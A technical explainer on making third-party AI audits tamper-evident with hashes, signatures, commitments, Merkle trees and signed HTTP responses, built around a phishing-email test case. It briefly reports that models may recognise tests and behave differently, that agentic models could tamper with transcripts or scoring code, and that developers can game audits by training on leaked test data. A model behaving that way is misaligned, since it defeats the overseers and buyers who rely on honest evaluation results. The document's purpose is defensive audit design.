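# Signing test suites and outputs in third-party AI audits

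## How an outside evaluation runs and where its results can be altered

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI model or the company behind it. The auditor typically sends the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, some look for bad behaviour, and others, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), assess the company's safety protocols. The questions and responses pass through computers that several parties control, and any of those parties could change them. Digital signatures and related cryptographic tools let readers of the audit report check whether anyone altered a record after its maker signed it.

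The developer is the company whose model is being audited. It usually also runs the serving infrastructure, the machines and software that receive a prompt, run the model and return its output. The auditor is the outside party that writes or chooses the tests, runs them and reports the result. A relying party is anyone who acts on the report without having been present for the audit, such as a regulator, a customer or an insurer.

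A relying party that doubts a result can seldom check it by repeating the test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, and that it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. After release, the developer may change the model, and even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. The relying party therefore has to depend mostly on the record of the original run.

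### One test case, from store to report

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 test cases, each a request that the model should refuse. The auditor sends them to the developer's API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's servers), marks each answer as a refusal or not, counts 940 refusals and publishes a score of 94.0%. A hospital chain will only buy a model that scores at least 95%. Such buyers may become common. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that campaigns for independent audits, thinks large customers and insurers could demand such audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

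Changing ten of the 1,000 answers would close the one-point gap, and nobody would notice the change from the score. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 1000} \approx 0.0075$, or 0.75 percentage points, so chance alone gives the published figure a margin of about 1.5 points either way, which is larger than the one-point change.

Take test case 417, a request for an email that tricks nurses into giving up their passwords.

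1. Case 417 starts in the auditor's store, a file or database that also holds the settings and the scoring rules. An outside attacker with a stolen login could rewrite the case, or just copy it and sell it, since a developer that has seen the tests in advance can train its model to pass them. The auditor's own staff could delete the case after the model fails it.
2. The runner, a program on the auditor's side, reads the case, adds the model's name and settings, and sends it off. Honest bugs live here: a wrong model name, a prompt cut short. So does a quiet form of cheating, which is to retry until the answer suits. If the model refuses case 417 only 60% of the time, three attempts give a $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ chance of at least one refusal to put in the file.
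3. The request may then pass through a gateway (a relay that forwards traffic to several companies' models under one account) or a cloud reseller that offers the developer's model on its own machines. Such an intermediary can read and change everything. Its likeliest motive is cost: it could send the request to a cheaper model, return a stored answer to a similar question, or trim a long prompt. It could also apply a safety filter of its own, in which case the "refusal" that the auditor counts never came from the model.
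4. At the developer's front end, software checks the account key, and the key tells the developer that the request comes from the auditor. The developer could now answer with a more cautious version of the model, or slip in an extra instruction to refuse. It has a sale to win. Nothing behind this point is visible from outside, a problem to which a later section returns.
5. The model writes an answer. NPR quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that models are growing so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where they believe no one is watching. A model that recognises case 417 as a test may refuse it for that reason. A model that works as an agent, with tools and access to files, could go further and tamper with the transcript or with the scoring code. Agents have already broken out of secured environments, as CNA's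 *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* notes.
6. The answer travels back through the same hops, each of which gets a second chance to change something, and reaches the scorer. The scorer may be a person, a short program or a second language model. If it is a language model behind another company's API, the whole chain repeats for every grade. A small edit to the grading instructions can shift hundreds of verdicts at once, so whoever can edit them has no need to touch the answers.
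7. The auditor adds up the grades and writes the report. Some auditors publish it in full themselves, but many readers meet the figure in the developer's "system card", the document that a company issues with a new model, and NPR found that details about how the results came about can be scant there. A developer could quote the 94.0% as "about 95%", or quote only the categories in which the model did well.

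Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's capacity and one for intent, meaning how much the threat depends on a motivated person. An access key posted publicly by mistake is at the bottom of both scales, and state espionage is at the top of both. A disgruntled contractor combines the lowest capacity with the highest intent. The grid is useful because it covers carelessness as well as malice, and a record that exposes tampering will usually expose a botched file transfer too.

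Tlaie and Farrell's catalogue of threats covers outsiders, insiders, infrastructure faults and leaks, mostly with an eye to theft of the developer's secrets, but it never treats the developer as a suspect. They mention that a remote party might submit a simplified or sanitised model only when discussing remedies, where they suggest checking the model's hash or signature before the evaluation starts. These priorities are wrong for an audit, because the developer has a strong motive to interfere and the best position on the path to do so. Evaluators seem to agree. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for "robust protections against interference from the evaluated companies".

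The auditor may also have a reason to alter the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it receives give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products. Anyone relying on an audit should therefore want evidence that holds up even if the auditor cheated.

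### Hashes, signatures, MACs and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3: one capital letter changes the whole value. Anyone can recompute a digest in an instant, but finding a different input that gives a particular SHA-256 digest would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. Finding any two inputs with the same digest takes around $2^{128}$, and this smaller number is the relevant one when the suspect wrote the file, because an author could prepare two versions in advance and swap them later. Both numbers are far out of reach. (A Merkle tree, which the next section builds, fixes all 1,000 cases with one such value.)

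A digest on its own has an obvious weakness. Whoever can replace the file can usually replace the digest beside it.

A digital signature removes that weakness. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key $sk$ secret and publishes the public key $pk$. The signer computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$ for a message $m$, and anyone can check it by running $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns yes or no. If the auditor signs the message "940 refusals in 1,000 cases" and someone changes 940 to 950, verification fails, and that person cannot produce a valid signature for the altered message without the private key.

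A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key $k$ that both ends share. The developer's server returns "refused" for case 417 together with a tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}(k, \text{"417: refused"})$. The auditor recomputes the tag and finds that it matches. Since the auditor knows it did not make the original tag itself, it can conclude that the answer arrived unchanged. A regulator cannot be sure of this, because the auditor also holds $k$ and could have produced a valid tag for "417: complied". The tag therefore cannot settle a dispute between the developer and the auditor.

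A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose the auditor chooses a pass mark of 95% before the run and wants to keep it private until the end, then prove that it did not lower the mark after seeing a score of 94.0%. It picks a long random number $r$ of fixed length, keeps it secret, and publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, \text{"95%"})$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "joined to". After the run it reveals $r$ and the pass mark, and anyone can recompute $c$. If the auditor hashed the pass mark alone, the developer could discover it early by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which digest matches.

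Of these four tools, an audit relies most on the signature. A signature shows a relying party that the message has not changed since it was signed (integrity) and that someone with the private key signed it (origin). Unlike a MAC, it also gives the relying party evidence that others can check without trusting whoever hands it over.

A signature ties a claim to a key, so if the claim turns out to be false, the key's owner cannot plausibly blame a transmission error. It does not show that the claim is true. An auditor that counted 940 refusals can sign a statement that it counted 950, and a developer's server can sign an answer from the wrong model. Both signatures would verify. Even when the signer is honest and the answer is genuine, the signature does not settle what the answer means. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told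 NPR that it is hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

API traffic normally runs over TLS (Transport Layer Security, the encryption behind "https" addresses), which detects tampering, so all of this may look redundant. In an opening handshake, the server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature, and the two ends agree on fresh secret keys. They then encrypt all data under those keys and attach an integrity tag to each piece. An attacker on the network between the two machines can't read case 417 or change it without being detected.

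However, TLS protects traffic only within a single connection. In the running example, the auditor's runner has a TLS connection to the gateway, and the gateway has a separate one to the developer's front end. The gateway decrypts each request and encrypts it again before sending it on. If it changes the request in between, neither connection registers an error, because each delivers exactly what its sender put in. The certificate that the runner checked identifies only the gateway, not the machines beyond it. Traffic can also be altered inside the developer's network, where the front end decrypts it before passing it to the machines that run the model.

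An auditor could avoid the gateway and connect to the developer directly. That would rule out tampering by the gateway, but a relying party would still have no way to check the results. Even if the auditor gave a regulator every encrypted byte of the session, along with the keys, the regulator couldn't confirm that the answers were genuine. The server's signature covers only the handshake. The answers carry MAC tags made with keys that both ends hold, so the auditor could have encrypted any answer and attached a valid tag. TLS lets the two parties authenticate each other's messages during a session, but Tlaie and Farrell want a trail that investigators can verify months or years later without trusting anyone's local logs. They propose to keep it on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. Signatures and simpler public logs can provide much of the same protection.

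### What pledges and laws require in late 2026

As of October 2026, outside audits rest mainly on promises, and the new rules deal far more with who the auditor is than with how anyone keeps the test records. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for technical controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them, none of these four layers is a rule about test records, and the accord leaves testing methods to future meetings among the companies. Ten AI companies have also agreed to permit some independent testing under the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration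 on AI safety and security*. Illinois has gone furthest in law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, though the audit concerns compliance with the Act and need not involve testing a model. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The Act's audit provisions do not require digital signatures on test data or tamper-evident records. The Act may even make such records harder to keep, because it allows a developer, on grounds such as trade secrets or security, to restrict the auditor from taking notes and from copying or retaining materials. In California, the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a register of AI auditors by 2029 and a "signed and dated statement"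 that the audit followed the law, which is again a signature on the report. The state's other new law sets up a voluntary scheme of independent verification organisations. The summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions working groups to identify standards, so a rule on signed records could still come from there.

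## Fixing and signing the test suite

No law or accord yet specifies what an auditor must sign, so auditors have to decide for themselves. Anything they leave unsigned can change later without invalidating the signature. The 94.0% in the running example depended on settings and software as well as the prompts, so signing only the prompts would leave the settings and software open to change.

### What the signature has to cover

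Each part of the suite offers its own way to move the score if the signature misses it.

| Part of the suite | What could change under a valid signature |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Someone swaps case 417 for a cruder request that any model would refuse. |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each prompt) | One added line, "decline anything about passwords", produces extra refusals. |
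| Attachments | A case refers to "staff-list.pdf", and someone replaces the file but keeps the name. |
| Expected answers and grading rules | "Refusal" now includes answers that open with a warning and then comply. |
| Sampling settings (randomness, length limit, number of attempts) | A very short length limit cuts answers off before the harmful part begins. |
| Scoring code | A search for the words "I can't" counts "I can't see why not" as a refusal. |
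| Container image (a packaged copy of the software that runs the tests) | The label "latest" points to a different package next week. |
| Tool versions | A broken email tool stops the model from sending the fraudulent message, and the scorer records good behaviour. |

The rule for combining repeated attempts can affect a score more than any prompt. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes an agent that scores 97% if one success in three attempts is enough, and about 34% if all three must succeed. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would get these scores ($1 - 0.3^3$ and $0.7^3$), so an auditor could report either one without changing the agent or the tests.

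ECP is a proposed common format for testing agents. It puts the tasks, expected results, permitted tool calls and report format into one file, the manifest, and a command checks that the file is well formed before any test runs. Wattamwar and colleagues call ECP an early-stage proposal and have no evidence yet that independent implementations work together. A single file is convenient to sign, and an auditor could add the digests of the scoring code and container image to it.

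If the grader is a language model behind another company's API, the auditor can't hash it and can only record its name and version. The company might change the model without changing either. The choice of grader affects scores. Wattamwar and colleagues cite research in which models inflated results by 10% to 25% when they graded answers from their own model family. An auditor that wants its signature to cover the grader can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and hash those files.

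### Canonical form

A hash function works on bytes, and the same test case can be stored as many different byte sequences. A program reads `{"id": 417, "attempts": 1}` and `{"attempts":1,"id":417}` as the same data, but their digests are completely different. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and some text editors add invisible characters at the ends of lines. A colleague who opens and saves the file could change its digest without changing a word. After a few such false alarms, people stop looking into mismatches, including the real ones.

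The auditor therefore chooses a canonical form, one agreed way to write each case as bytes, so that signer and checker hash the same bytes. For JSON, the text format in the example above, the published scheme RFC 8785 sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and sets one format for numbers. It does not convert one version of "é" to the other, so the auditor has to settle that separately.

Attachments can stay in their own files if the test case contains their digests. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on audio training data, does this with entries that each combine a sample's identifier, its label and the digests of its two files, so even one changed label reveals tampering.

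### Salting the cases

Suppose the suite also contains multiple-choice questions from a public source. The auditor publishes the SHA-256 digest of each answer so that it can keep the answer key private for now and prove later that the key never changed. One digest begins 6b23c0d5. The digests of "A", "B", "C" and "D" begin 559aead0, df7e70e5, 6b23c0d5 and 3f39d5c3, so anyone can work out that the answer is C by hashing at most four letters.

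To prevent this, the auditor joins each case to a fresh, secret 32-byte random number, called a salt, before hashing it. Someone testing the guess "C" then has to guess the salt too, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. This is the commitment from the previous section, applied to every case. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the same construction to keep records about training data from being falsified.

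Every case needs its own salt. To reveal case 417, the auditor must also reveal its salt, and if all 1,000 cases shared that salt, the other 999 would be open to guessing again.

### Building the tree and signing the root

Let $c_i$ be case $i$ in canonical form and $r_i$ its salt. The auditor computes a digest for each case, called a leaf:

$$\ell_i = H(0 \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, c_i)$$

The position $i$ goes into the hash so that nobody can reorder the cases. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking that a hired provider trained a model as agreed, also hashes each item's position into its leaf. The 0 at the front marks a leaf. Digests higher in the tree use a 1 instead, which stops anyone from presenting one of them as a test case.

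Next the auditor pairs neighbouring leaves, hashes each pair as $H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$, and repeats the process on the resulting digests. Adding 24 blank leaves to the 1,000 real ones gives 1,024 leaves, which reduce to 512 digests, then 256, and after ten rounds to one, the root of the Merkle tree. Changing one letter of case 417 changes its leaf and all ten digests above it, including the root.

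To prove later that case 417 belonged to the suite, the auditor reveals the case, its salt and the ten digests that a checker needs to compute the root from that case's leaf. The first digest is the leaf of case 418, the second covers cases 419 and 420, the third covers 421 to 424, and the tenth covers everything from 513 upwards. The checker computes the root and compares it with the published one. At 32 bytes each, the ten digests come to 320 bytes, and the checker learns nothing about the other 999 cases. This list of digests is an inclusion proof, which *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, calls an authentication path. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so a suite of a million needs only 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

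A suite of 1,000 cases does not need a tree. The auditor could publish all 1,000 leaves as a plain list, which would take only 32,000 bytes and be simpler to check. A tree becomes worthwhile when the suite is large or when many people each want to check a few cases.

The auditor puts the root in a manifest with the suite's name and version, the number of cases, the date, and the digests of everything else in the table above, then signs the whole manifest. If only the root were signed, an auditor could present last year's root as this year's, or pair the right tests with the wrong settings. In *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a scheme for proving where a speech recording came from, the issuer likewise signs the root along with an identifier for the recording and a digest of the settings. The auditor can use any standard signature scheme, and the choice between a long-lived key and a short-lived certificate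 is a matter of key management.

The auditor publishes the signed manifest before sending the first request. A date inside the manifest proves little, since the auditor wrote it. The developer should receive a copy in advance, and everyone else can check a public log to see when the root appeared.

### What each party gets from it

The runner can recompute the root before it starts and stop if the value has changed, as the training program in *Poisoned Acoustics* does with its data. If an attacker used a stolen login to rewrite case 417 in the auditor's store, this check would stop the run, unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key.

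Signing the test suite protects the developer from an auditor that changes the tests afterwards. If the model scores 96% and the auditor then replaces easy cases with harder ones or tightens the definition of a refusal, the suite will no longer match the manifest that the developer already holds.

Signing the test suite protects a relying party against an auditor that drops cases the model failed. The model in the running example failed 60 of 1,000 cases. If the auditor left out eleven of those failures, the model would have 940 refusals in 989 cases, or 95.05%, and the hospital chain would buy it. With a signed manifest that lists all 1,000 cases, the chain can see that eleven are missing without access to the prompts.

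It can also ask the auditor to open a random sample. Suppose the auditor has altered 50 of the 1,000 cases since signing. A random sample of 60 would include at least one altered case with a probability of about $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$, and the auditor couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The other 940 cases stay secret and usable.

These measures do not stop an auditor from preparing two suites, running both and publishing only the manifest of the one that gave the better score. Publishing every root before the run makes this harder, because the unused root stays visible and others can ask about it. A signature also does not improve the tests, since an auditor can sign 1,000 requests so crude that every model refuses them.

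### Keeping the tests secret is a separate job

Hashes and signatures reveal changes to the test cases, but they don't prevent or detect copying, so a thief could copy and sell case 417 without altering any digest. To guard against this, the auditor needs to encrypt the stored cases, let only a few people decrypt them, and record who does. The auditor also needs to keep the salts secret, because a leaked salt makes its case guessable, and to avoid losing them, because without the salt the auditor can never prove what the case was.

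Encryption also stops hiding the prompts from the developer once the run begins, because the developer's servers must receive them in readable form for the model to process them. The expected answers and grading rules can stay with the auditor. If the auditor expects to reveal prompts but not answers, it should give each prompt and each answer its own salt and leaf.

### Committing to the model

The auditor's manifest fixes the questions, but the developer could still train the model further during the audit, or keep several versions and choose afterwards which one to say was tested. The developer therefore makes a matching commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves.

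A format for this already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open software. The signing tool lists every file in the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces that the model reads), and records a digest for each. One signature covers the entire list and is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

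Signing each file separately would be simpler, but users could then mix signed files from different versions and every signature would still verify, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. The same problem arises if an auditor signs its test cases one by one. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small IBM model, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again, which fails with a signature mismatch.

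Companies already use the format for models that people download. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF wants users to check the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a model library, deploys it, or uses it as the starting point for another model.

These checks work because the user has the files and can hash them. With a closed model, neither the auditor nor the relying party has the files. The developer could publish just the signed list of digests, but outsiders could then compare it with the digests of public models and might learn, for example, whose tokenizer the developer had copied. To avoid this, the developer can publish a salted commitment, which is a hash of the list combined with a long random number. If a dispute arises, the developer can reveal the list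 and the number to a court or a regulator, which can check them against the published hash.

Google, which helped to develop the signing library, says that the guarantee assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure. An auditor cannot assume this, because the infrastructure belongs to the developer being audited. The commitment fixes a set of files, but it does not show that those files produced the answers to the auditor's prompts. The developer's list should also include the system prompt and the safety filters, not only the weights. Otherwise, the developer can add a stricter filter for the week of the audit without breaking its commitment.

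Google also hopes to extend signing to datasets, and plans to work with other companies on tamper-proof records of evaluation results. An auditor could already use the same tool to sign a folder of test cases. The tool hashes whole files, so adding a random salt to each file would hide its contents. The file names would stay readable, so they should not reveal anything about the tests.

### Fix the model before the developer sees the tests

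If the developer sees the tests before it commits to a model, the audit can be worthless even when both commitments are valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studies schemes in which a developer commits to a secret model and then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model passes the auditor's test. The proof establishes the model's score on the test data, but not how the model will do on other data, which is what buyers care about.

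In Luck and colleagues' threat model, the auditor follows the rules but the developer does not. The developer can choose any training data and weights, and the auditor sees neither. The cryptography prevents the developer from swapping the model after committing to it, but in the main scenarios the developer learns some or all of the audit data before it has to commit. The researchers consider this realistic because many published schemes use public datasets and auditors typically give companies the data without first making them finalise the model.

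Their example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and faces an auditor that demands 95% accuracy. The insurer builds its training data so that the model learns the right answers to the auditor's cases and denies almost everything else. Because the fraud is in the data and the training procedure runs correctly, even a proof of correct training would pass.

Luck and colleagues tried this with decision trees, simple models that classify each case through a series of questions, using six standard datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. They mostly used 1,000 audit cases and set aside 30% of each dataset to test the model on fresh data. In the most extreme result, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair between men and women in the audit while it treated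 them about as unequally as possible outside it. The attacks worked even when the developer knew only a small fraction of the audit data. Two standard statistical tests, which compare the averages and spread of the training and audit data, detected none of the forged datasets.

The extreme numbers are partly due to the choice of model, since a decision tree can learn one answer for a case and the opposite for its nearest neighbour. Neural networks are harder to steer this way. In an early experiment with employment data, they averaged 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on fresh data. None of these experiments involved a language model, so the size of the gap for language models is unknown. But a developer like the one in the running example needs only one percentage point, and the neural networks gained 19. Training a language model on leaked test questions is also a much more ordinary way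 to cheat than forging a dataset.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six fail outright. The other three leave out details needed to decide whether they are vulnerable, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would allow the attack. Of the three schemes that resist the attack, two keep checking the model on users' own queries after deployment. In the third, the developer commits to its model and the customer commits to its test set before the customer reveals any tests, and each side deposits money that it can lose by cheating. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the six vulnerable schemes is not broken. The proofs are correct but establish less than a buyer would assume.

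The proposed remedy is a strict order of events:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The developer proves that the committed model reaches the required score on those cases.

Luck and colleagues prove that this template is secure with any sound commitment and proof system if the sample is large enough. The template does not cover properties that have no test data. One of their attacks defeats a certificate of differential privacy (a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data) by duplicating people's records, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the audit. In an ordinary audit through an API, the first two steps stay the same, and the third becomes a normal test run without the proof.

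This order is compatible with publishing the root of the test suite before the run, because a salted root reveals nothing about the cases. The auditor can publish the root first, let the developer commit second and send the prompts last. The remaining danger is that the suite leaks while in storage. Writing the cases only after the developer commits would remove that danger, but the developer could then not be sure that the auditor chose its tests before having a reason to prefer a particular result. As a compromise, the auditor can sign a large pool in advance, say 20,000 cases, and select from it after the developer commits, using a random number to which both sides contribute. A developer that had stolen a tenth of the pool would then know roughly a tenth of the selected cases.

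### How many fresh cases an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the score on a random sample is likely to stray from the model's true rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the score on $n$ independent cases and $p$ the true rate, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{p} - p| \ge \delta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

For a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence, the auditor sets $\delta = 0.03$ and the right-hand side to 0.05:

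$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.03^2} \approx 2{,}050$$

The same formula gives a margin of 4.3 points for the 1,000 cases in the running example. The margin in the previous section was only 1.5 points because it used the measured score of 94%, and scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample than scores near 50%. Hoeffding's bound gives a wider margin because it holds for any true rate. Resolving the one-point difference between 94% and 95% with this bound would take about 18,400 cases.

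The margin also affects what a pass means. In Luck and colleagues' accuracy audit, the auditor tolerates an error rate $t$ and passes any model whose measured error is at most $t + \delta$, but can be confident only that the true error is at most $t + 2\delta$. If the hospital chain tolerates 5% failures and the margin is 3 points, the model with 6% measured failures passes, and the chain learns that the true figure is probably no higher than 11%. The rule is lenient so that a model with a true error of exactly 5% will seldom fail by bad luck. A chain that wants assurance that the model succeeds at least 95% of the time should instead subtract the margin from the tolerated error rate and require 98% on the test, which would fail many models that are good enough. Larger samples reduce this trade-off. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, Luck and colleagues get the probability of either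 kind of mistake below 0.1%.

All these figures assume independent random draws from a defined population of requests. Fifty rewordings of the email to the nurses provide far less information than fifty unrelated requests. The bound does not apply to a set that experts wrote by hand to probe for weaknesses, because such a set is not a random sample, though it may be useful for finding faults.

Fresh cases can also be used only once, because the runner sends them to the developer, who may train the next version of the model on them. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to gathering new data each time: cryptographic methods that keep the cases hidden even during the test, and continuous audits on users' own queries. Both have drawbacks, which they leave to later research. Without either method, monthly releases would use up 24,600 test cases a year at a margin of 3 points.

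## Signing requests and responses

The auditor's manifest fixes the content of case 417, and the developer's commitment fixes which model is tested, but neither covers the requests and responses sent during the run. A gateway can edit the answer on its way back, and the auditor can edit it afterwards. To make such edits detectable, the developer's server signs a short record of each exchange, and the auditor stores that record with the answer.

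### Building the record field by field

Suppose the model complies with case 417 and writes the email that tricks the nurses. If the server signs a digest of its output, a gateway can't replace the email with "I can't help with that" without being detected.

A signature on the output alone doesn't show which request produced it. Anyone who handles the files could swap the email with the signed refusal from case 416, and both signatures would still verify. The score would stay at 94.0%, but the failure would move out of the healthcare category, which a hospital chain reads most closely. The record therefore needs a digest of the exact request, including the system prompt and the settings.

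A gateway can also replay responses to identical requests. If the auditor sends case 417 three times, the gateway can save the first refusal and return it twice more to avoid paying for two model calls. The request digest matches each time and the signature is genuine. To prevent this, the auditor attaches a fresh random number, called a nonce, to each request, and the server copies it into the record. The auditor must choose the nonce because, if the server chose it, a gateway could collect signed answers in advance through its own account and return whichever it preferred, and each would have a nonce the auditor had never seen.

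A sequence number preserves the order of the answers. Without it, someone could reorder the records to hide a change during the run, such as a jump in refusals after the developer tightens a safety filter. There will also be a gap in the numbers if a gateway submits the same request and nonce several times and forwards only the best answer. The next section covers missing and repeated runs.

The request digest covers the settings the auditor requested, but the server may apply others, such as a limit of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The record should list the settings the server used. It should also give the model version, ideally with the salted commitment the developer published before the run. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes its score could claim the auditor had tested an older model.

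The timestamp prevents either side from presenting answers from March as answers from October, provided that the auditor compares it with its own clock on arrival. The key identifier specifies which public key the checker should use. Without it, a checker might try every key it has for the developer until one works, and would then accept a signature from an experimental server as one from the real service.

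The machine that runs the model should make the signature. If the front end makes it, software between the model and the front end can change the answer before it is signed.

### Signing the HTTP message

API requests and responses are sent as HTTP messages, which have header fields and a body. Two internet standards together let a server sign them. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, RFC 9421) defines how to sign chosen parts of a message, but not the body. *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, RFC 9530) defines a header field called Content-Digest, which holds a digest of the body and can be covered by the signature.

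The signer and the checker each build a text called the signature base from their own copies of the messages, with one line for each covered part. For case 417 it could look like this:

```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:(digest of the answer):
"@method";req: POST
"@path";req: /v1/respond
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:(digest of the request):
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req
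  "@path";req "content-digest";req);created=1792574047;
  nonce="c41f...09be";keyid="dev-serving-2026-10-b"
```

The server signs this text. (The last entry is a single line, split here to fit.) The lines marked `req` come from the request. The server doesn't send those values back, so the auditor must keep a copy of the request to rebuild them. If a gateway trimmed the prompt, the server's text contains the digest of the trimmed version and the auditor's text contains the digest of the full one, so verification fails. Backman and colleagues advise servers not to sign request values that an intermediary has altered, because the client couldn't verify the result. In an audit, however, that failure is useful because it reveals that the gateway altered the request.

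The server's signature can cover the request body only if the auditor sent a Content-Digest with it. The auditor can also use the Accept-Signature field to ask the server to sign its response with a specific nonce. If a gateway replays an old signature, that signature won't contain the new nonce.

Even a correct signature can fail to protect a careless checker:

- The signature covers the Content-Digest field, not the body itself. A checker that verifies the signature but never hashes the body will miss a changed answer.
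- A message without its signature fields is still valid HTTP, so a gateway can simply delete them. The runner must treat a missing signature as a failure. Backman and colleagues recommend testing checkers with bad signatures as well as good ones, since a checker that has been switched off accepts both.
- The standard also allows MACs. An attacker could compute a MAC using the developer's public key as if it were a shared secret, and a naive checker that let the message dictate the algorithm would accept it. The auditor should fix the algorithm in advance.

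The auditor can sign its requests too. The developer's server can then reject an altered prompt, and the developer gains proof of what the auditor asked. However, the server's signature on its reply must cover the full request, not just the auditor's signature. Backman and colleagues describe an attack in which someone intercepts the request and creates a new key under which the same signature bytes are valid for a different request. The server answers the attacker's request, and its signed reply looks to the auditor like an answer to the original.

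Proxies are the main practical difficulty. Under the standard, a signature remains valid after harmless changes, such as reordered header fields or extra spaces around a value. Verification fails if a proxy changes a host name or path that the signature covers, or if it compresses the body differently, because the digest depends on the encoding. In one of the standard's examples, a proxy checks the client's signature, then changes the host name, which breaks that signature, and adds its own. The server then has to trust the proxy's check, so this helps little if an auditor uses signatures because it distrusts the gateway. Gateways for AI models may also translate requests between different companies' formats, which changes the whole body.

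Backman and colleagues warn that frequent failures lead people to switch off the checks. They suggest that the two sides compare their signature bases to find the part that changed, but keep signing that part if they suspect an attack.

### Signing an envelope that can be stored

The server could instead put the record in a signed envelope, a small self-contained file. JSON Web Signature (JWS) and the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) are two common formats. JWS encodes a header and the content as letters, digits and a few symbols, then signs the result. DSSE signs the content's bytes along with a label for the content type. With either format, the checker verifies the stored bytes directly and doesn't need to rebuild them from network traffic.

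Backman and colleagues see two drawbacks in envelopes. The signed content must arrive intact, and it must repeat parts of the HTTP message, which the checker must then compare with the message itself. The repetition is an advantage in an audit because a regulator who investigates in 2029 will have the auditor's files but no live connection, and an envelope contains everything the server signed.

The auditor can check an HTTP signature that late only if it has kept the status, the path, every covered header field and both bodies exactly as encoded. Programming libraries often hide some of these from the runner. Saving the signature base would be easier, but Backman and colleagues caution that a checker given a ready-made base may accept a message that doesn't match it.

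An envelope can also survive a gateway that translates formats, if the gateway passes it along untouched. Because the translation changes the HTTP body, both sides should instead hash the prompt, system prompt and settings in canonical form. An auditor that can get only one kind of signature should ask for the envelope. An HTTP signature is a useful addition because the runner can reject a bad response as soon as it arrives.

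### Streamed answers

AI services often send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it. The header goes out before the body, so a signature in the header can't cover text that doesn't exist yet. HTTP allows fields after the body, called trailers, but Polli and Pardue point out that intermediaries may drop them. It is safer to send the signed record as the last item in the stream itself.

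Streaming makes it easy to cut an answer short. A model might respond to case 417 with "I can't encourage phishing, but for a training exercise you could send this", followed by the complete email. If a gateway closes the connection after the first four words, the scorer will probably count the answer as a refusal.

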